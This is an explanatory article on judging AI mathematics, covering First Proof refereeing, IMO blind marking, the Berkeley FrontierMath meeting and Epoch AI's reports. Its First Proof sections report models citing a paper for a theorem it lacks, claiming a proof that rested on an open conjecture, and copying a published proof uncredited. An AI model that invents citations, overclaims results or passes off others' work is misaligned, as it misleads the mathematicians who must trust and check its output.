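The exact scores are unreliable because, for each of the ten failed attempts, the points in the report's step-by-step table add up to half a point or a full point more than the listed score. Using the table's totals would raise the average to 2.9, but most attempts would still be far from a solution. The short-answer mark, one success in eleven, doesn't reflect this partial progress. The model's stated confidence was also uninformative, since it called its answer "our best guess" even in the successful attempt.

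### The 2025 findings and the mathematics of 2026

The view that AI lacked mathematical creativity was still common in early 2026. In an Epoch AI podcast from January, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said that models hadn't really succeeded on problems that required creativity. He said the open problems that AI had solved by then were about as hard as an easy or middling IMO problem. He also doubted that better literature search raised mathematicians' productivity by more than a percent or two, since finding papers isn't the main bottleneck in research.

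In February, 11 mathematicians asked AI models to prove ten lemmas, minor theorems that lead up to a larger result. They chose ones they thought would take some originality. Scientific American reported that no model came close to solving them all.

*AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a Google system that solved 23 of 48 Tier 4 problems (48%) in May, seven months after Deep Think's record of 10%. Epoch's staff entered the problems, which the developers never saw. Three of the 23 were problems no earlier system had solved.

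Also in May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning…* (2026). In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

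The 2025 verdict therefore no longer describes what AI can do in mathematics, though it may have been right about Grok 4 and Deep Think. Burnham wrote in 2025 that if AI began solving problems like the one about Turbo the snail, he would expect more breakthroughs in mathematics and science. The breakthroughs have come, but the Turbo problem is no longer much use for testing his prediction because its solution is public.

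A famous problem may also be solvable without a new kind of idea. In Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (August 2026), Burnham wrote that, as far as he could tell from mathematicians' accounts, AI's insights so far were all of a kind that people regularly have. He wrote this after the unit distance result and before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The complaint about gaps in proofs has become less serious where a computer can check the argument. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), which calls 2026 a turning point, describes the new method as "proof by vibe", in which software directs the model and a compiler checks the result. A model can still guess and skip steps while it searches, but Lean won't accept the proof until every step is there. Alpöge released his proof in Lean, and Lean's community certified it the next day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean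 verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Proofs in ordinary language don't have this protection. Litt counted 12 or 13 new preprints from September and October 2025 that mentioned the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, in their titles or abstracts. All but one were nonsense, and he believed from their style that language models had written them. Such papers used to take him ten seconds to dismiss, but now took a few minutes. This is Naskręcki's problem with convincing but wrong proofs, on a larger scale.

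A proof checker also doesn't address Ivanisvili's complaint, because Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions but can't check whether a survey credits it to the right paper. None of these 2026 results measures how often newer models invent references.

Epoch AI found that 25% of mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the increase may come from mathematicians becoming more willing to disclose their use of AI.

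### The flagstone problem

One of the simplest errors in the Deep Think report lasted longer than the verdict on creativity. It involves a problem from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems on which leading models score close to 100%. The task is to find how many trucks a company needs to deliver 80 flagstones in one trip, if each flagstone weighs 75 pounds and each truck can carry 2,000 pounds.

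Moving the flagstones takes four trucks. One truck can take 26 stones, which weigh 1,950 pounds, but a 27th would bring the load to 2,025, which is over the limit. Three trucks therefore carry only 78 stones, and the last two need a fourth. Deep Think answered three, which would be correct if stones could be split between trucks, because their total weight of 6,000 pounds is exactly three full loads. Burnham admitted that he also got it wrong at first.

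For the Grok 4 report, he had tested several models on this problem and on another with a tempting wrong answer. In the second problem, the model has to describe the solid formed by gluing together two particular tetrahedra. The solid is a pyramid with five faces, because two of the triangles left exposed lie in the same plane and form a square. The tempting answer is six faces, since the two tetrahedra have eight in total and the gluing hides two.

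| Model | Flagstones, correct out of 10 | Tetrahedra, correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 |
| o4-mini-high | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | – | 0 |

Burnham ran these tests through the models' APIs. In xAI's web app, Grok 4 got the flagstone problem wrong about half the time, and he didn't know why.

In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Burnham wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got his favourite GSM8K question wrong in May 2026. He had described the flagstone problem in similar terms in the Grok 4 report. He compared such mistakes to the cognitive biases that lead people to give the obvious answer without thinking carefully, and said the mistakes were getting harder to find. He also suspected that they mattered little in practice, because a model working on a longer task would be more likely to notice its own error.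 Grok 4's miscalculation on Panova's research problem is a small piece of evidence against that, though Grok 4 is a much older model.

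## Stricter ways of using expert judgement

Experts' impressions can mislead just as benchmark scores can. A mathematician who tries a model for a day or two may give too much weight to fluent writing, to one striking success or to what colleagues say they saw. All three may have affected experts' impressions at a meeting Epoch AI held in Berkeley, California, in May 2025. Very different accounts of the meeting soon appeared.

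### The Berkeley meeting

Epoch gathered about 30 mathematicians for a weekend to finish the problems for Tier 4 of FrontierMath. According to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, they worked in groups of six on problems that they could solve but OpenAI's o4-mini could not. Each problem the model failed to solve earned its author $7,500.

The article relies heavily on Ken Ono of the University of Virginia, who helped lead the meeting and was also a consultant for Epoch. Ono said that colleagues had described the models as "approaching mathematical genius". He had given o4-mini what he called a good PhD-level problem and watched it search the literature, try a simpler version and reach a correct answer in about ten minutes. The article added that the model took minutes to do work that would take an expert weeks or months. *AI outsmarted 30 of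 the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting*, the version republished in Live Science, says the model answered some of the "world's hardest solvable problems". The magazine's own page has "field's" instead of "world's".

Asok (2025), in *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update*, gave a more restrained account on the blog of the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit. Five other mathematicians contributed, including Greta Panova, who also evaluated Grok 4 for Epoch. Asok disputed two of the press's claims. Asok wrote that the meeting wasn't secret in any dramatic sense, since Epoch had advertised it on social media and the non-disclosure agreement covered only the problems. Asok also considered it an exaggeration, or at least open to interpretation, to call the models "faster" or "better" than professional mathematicians, because calculators are faster too, and even automating complicated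 algebra would leave most of mathematical discovery untouched.

Asok also described the problems differently, saying that the participants mostly didn't think of them as research problems. Each needed a definite answer that a computer could check, and in research nobody knows in advance whether a problem has one. The models got some of their correct answers by solving a much simpler related problem, which Asok compared to getting an exam question right for the wrong reason. In geometry and topology, the models couldn't draw or manipulate simple knot diagrams.

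The two accounts agree on a good deal. Asok found the models good at producing lists of references and writing code, and said that mathematicians were impressed. Nothing in the post refutes Ono's example. But Asok described an "echo effect", in which stories of solved problems passed from group to group, and said that mathematicians often believe a confident claim of a solution without checking the details. Thirty people who hear the same story don't provide thirty independent observations. The attendees also weren't a random sample, because the meeting attracted mathematicians already interested in AI.

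### Marking olympiad proofs

One safeguard is blind grading, in which judges don't know who or what wrote a solution. MathArena used it for the 2025 IMO, with a fixed marking scheme and two judges who marked each solution independently. Grok 4 scored 12%, or about 5 of 42 points. With a prompt supplied by xAI, it scored 21%, or about 9 points.

Many of the original responses gave an answer without an argument, and judges can only mark what is written. Blind grading kept them from favouring or punishing Grok 4 because of its name, but they still couldn't tell whether the model was unable to write a proof or hadn't understood that it should.

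Google submitted its gold-medal solutions to the same contest anonymously, and they went through the official judging. Burnham explained on Epoch AI's podcast in May 2026 that two judges mark every solution using a detailed rubric, which they extend when contestants do something it doesn't cover. He said the judges also argue back and forth for their assessments.

Burnham called this an "amazing benchmark" and was surprised that so few people had remarked on it. In Epoch AI's newsletter the same month, he proposed that evaluators use other settings where people already judge each other's work. They could test whether an AI system can win a best-paper award at a machine-learning conference, publish an article in a law review or win a short-story contest. He thought such tests would be messier than today's benchmarks but in many ways more informative.

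The olympiad, however, is unusually well suited to expert judging. Its judges have model solutions, a marking scheme and decades of practice, and all the contestants answer the same six questions. The judges of a short-story contest may have the practice, but they have none of the other advantages. The prize also goes to only one entry, so the result is weak evidence of how good the others were.

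### First Proof

The closest thing to olympiad judging for research mathematics is First Proof, a project that tests AI on problems mathematicians have solved but not yet published. Its first batch, ten lemmas from February 2026, had no formal grading. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reported that OpenAI believed six of its ten solutions were probably correct, and that mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of those six. OpenAI's models had also worked with feedback from human experts. Moskowitz's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* adds that some submitted solutions were nearly impossible to check.

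The organisers therefore ran the second batch themselves (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). They chose ten problems with human proofs of at most eight pages and gave each system 24 hours to answer all ten without help. They replaced the systems' names with animal names, and 30 specialists met at Harvard for two days in June to referee the 39 solutions, with two or three reading each one.

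The referees could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. They could count an error as minor only if they were confident that a specialist could fix it and that they wouldn't need to check the correction themselves. A correct and comprehensible proof couldn't be graded lower than minor revisions, however badly it was written or referenced. The editors then settled on a single verdict, and the top two grades counted as a pass.

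| System | Passes | Essentially flawless | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 of 9 | 2 | $3,186 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 of 10 | 2 | $117 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 5 of 10 | 1 | $4,799 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 of 10 | 0 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil and the UCLA system are harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times and check its work. Both relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro. ProofCouncil lost one problem to errors in OpenAI's API. Between them, the four systems passed seven of the ten problems.

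In *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, Castelvecchi (2026) concluded that the AI systems had fallen short of top mathematicians. The test doesn't quite support that comparison. The organisers picked problems that people had already solved and that several AI models had failed in preliminary trials, and no mathematician attempted all ten in a day.

The referees' reports are more informative than the totals. One problem was to determine whether a heat equation with random noise and a sharp push at zero has at most one invariant distribution (a distribution of states that stays the same over time). ProofCouncil proved that it does, using a different route from the authors', and all three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. ChatGPT reached the same conclusion, but it cited a theorem as holding everywhere when the theorem allows exceptions on a set of probability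 zero. The editors thought a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate.

Another problem had no complete answer to check against. It involves coins that each land heads with probability p and have weights that add up to 1. The goal is to find every p for which the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights. Three equally weighted coins rule out every p between 1/3 and 1/2. In that range, at least two coins must land heads for the total to reach p, and the probability of this, 3p² − 2p³, is less than p.

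Mathematicians suspect that the inequality holds for every p up to 1/3, but the mathematicians who posed the problem had proved it only up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil passed with a proof for p = 1/k and, by an apparently new argument, for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. ChatGPT claimed to prove it for the whole range up to 1/3 and failed, because its proof needed a lemma that would have settled a form of an open conjecture. ChatGPT's answer might well have scored higher than ProofCouncil's if both had been graded against an answer key.

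Specialists also recognised borrowed work. Three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. Two of them did not cite his paper, and one of those two adapted it almost line by line in places. One referee, evidently Schwartz himself, called the omission "pretty shocking". On another problem, ChatGPT deduced the result from a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to the problem's author, but the paper it cited contains no such theorem.

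### How hard the checking was

Abouzaid told Moskowitz that a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions". Some correct proofs were so clumsy that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them. The systems tended to spell out routine steps and give too little detail on difficult ones, much as Panova and Naskręcki had found with Grok 4. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) quotes Lauren Williams, another organiser, describing the grading as a "painful, thankless task".

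Even so, the referees seem to have agreed most of the time. For the first nine problems, the editors' summaries make every referee's verdict clear on 20 solutions, and the referees chose the same grade on 18 of them. On one of the other two, they split between two passing grades (essentially flawless and minor revisions), and on the other they debated between two failing grades (major revisions and rejection).

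The true rate of agreement is probably lower, because an editor is more likely to spell out the verdicts when they are unanimous. The referees were also in the same building and could ask each other to clarify points of mathematics, so their judgements weren't fully independent. Howlett reported that some solutions were so close to the pass mark that the best system's total could be six or seven. Everyone knew that an AI had written the solutions, and the blinding only hid which system it was.

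The organisers changed the marking for the third batch, in October 2026, and had roughly 30 referees score correctness, exposition and attribution separately. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scale for correctness as −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct. A system that submitted nothing scored zero, so a wrong proof could score lower than no proof. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey whose authors include nine people who worked on the UCLA system, points out that this scoring makes the burden of reading bad proofs part of the evaluation.

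ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten problems, and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. MerLean, another academic harness, solved four. Anthropic's system Siege solved three and declined to answer five. Humanize, which ran on a model whose weights anyone can download, solved none. According to First Proof (2026), only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's.

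The best system had therefore gone from six problems to nine in four months. Some of that gain must be real progress, but *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two batches because both the problems and the rubric changed.

### Epoch's own work as a test

Epoch has since applied hand grading to its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%.

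*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a November follow-up, covered six models, none of which met Epoch's standard for an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Hong found that the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They could still be useful, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Hong's assessment is closer to the comments of the four commissioned mathematicians than to a benchmark result, but it includes a score. That score reflects what one research group wants from its staff, so another employer might rank the models differently.

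### Cost, speed and repeatability

| Design | Judges | Blind? | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's 2025 reports | 2 per model | No | No common scheme |
| MathArena, 2025 IMO | 2 per solution | Yes | 7 points per problem |
| Official judging, 2025 IMO | 2 per solution | Google's entry was anonymous | 7 points per problem, with a rubric the judges extend |
| First Proof, second batch | 2 or 3 per solution | Yes | Four grades |
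| First Proof, third batch | 2 or 3 per solution | Yes | Separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution |

The stricter designs need far more expert time. Thirty referees worked for two days on 39 solutions, which is about a day and a half of a specialist's time per solution, not counting the time spent writing the problems and refereeing the human proofs. In the third batch, GPT-6 Astra answered all ten questions for $36, so the judging must have cost many times more than the answers.

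Software might eventually take over some of the marking. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) collected experts' marks out of 7 for AI proofs of 145 competition problems so that developers could test automatic graders against those marks. Burnham said on the podcast that he found AI judges tempting but wasn't sure how far he believed in them for fuzzy judgements. Hong's study gives his doubt some support, since the models preferred their own output to better human work.

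First Proof is also slow. The organisers announced the second batch in mid-March and published the results on 10 June. Two mathematicians can start work as soon as they have access to a model, which matters when a newer model may replace it within months.

Neither approach is easy to repeat. First Proof publishes its problems and solutions along with the results, so each batch needs new problems. Free use is even harder to reproduce, because a conversation depends on what the mathematician asks next. An easy partial remedy is to give different models the same problems, as Ivanisvili did when he gave eight to both Deep Think and GPT-5 Pro. Having two mathematicians exchange problems and mark each other's anonymised answers would take little extra work.

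Free use does cover work that the stricter tests leave out. First Proof examines only proofs, and Abouzaid and colleagues write that they have no concrete proposals for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. The evidence on whether it can is still anecdotal. Nikhil Srivastava, one of First Proof's organisers, told Moskowitz about a colleague who had used AI to generate 100 research questions over a few months, one of which was really good.
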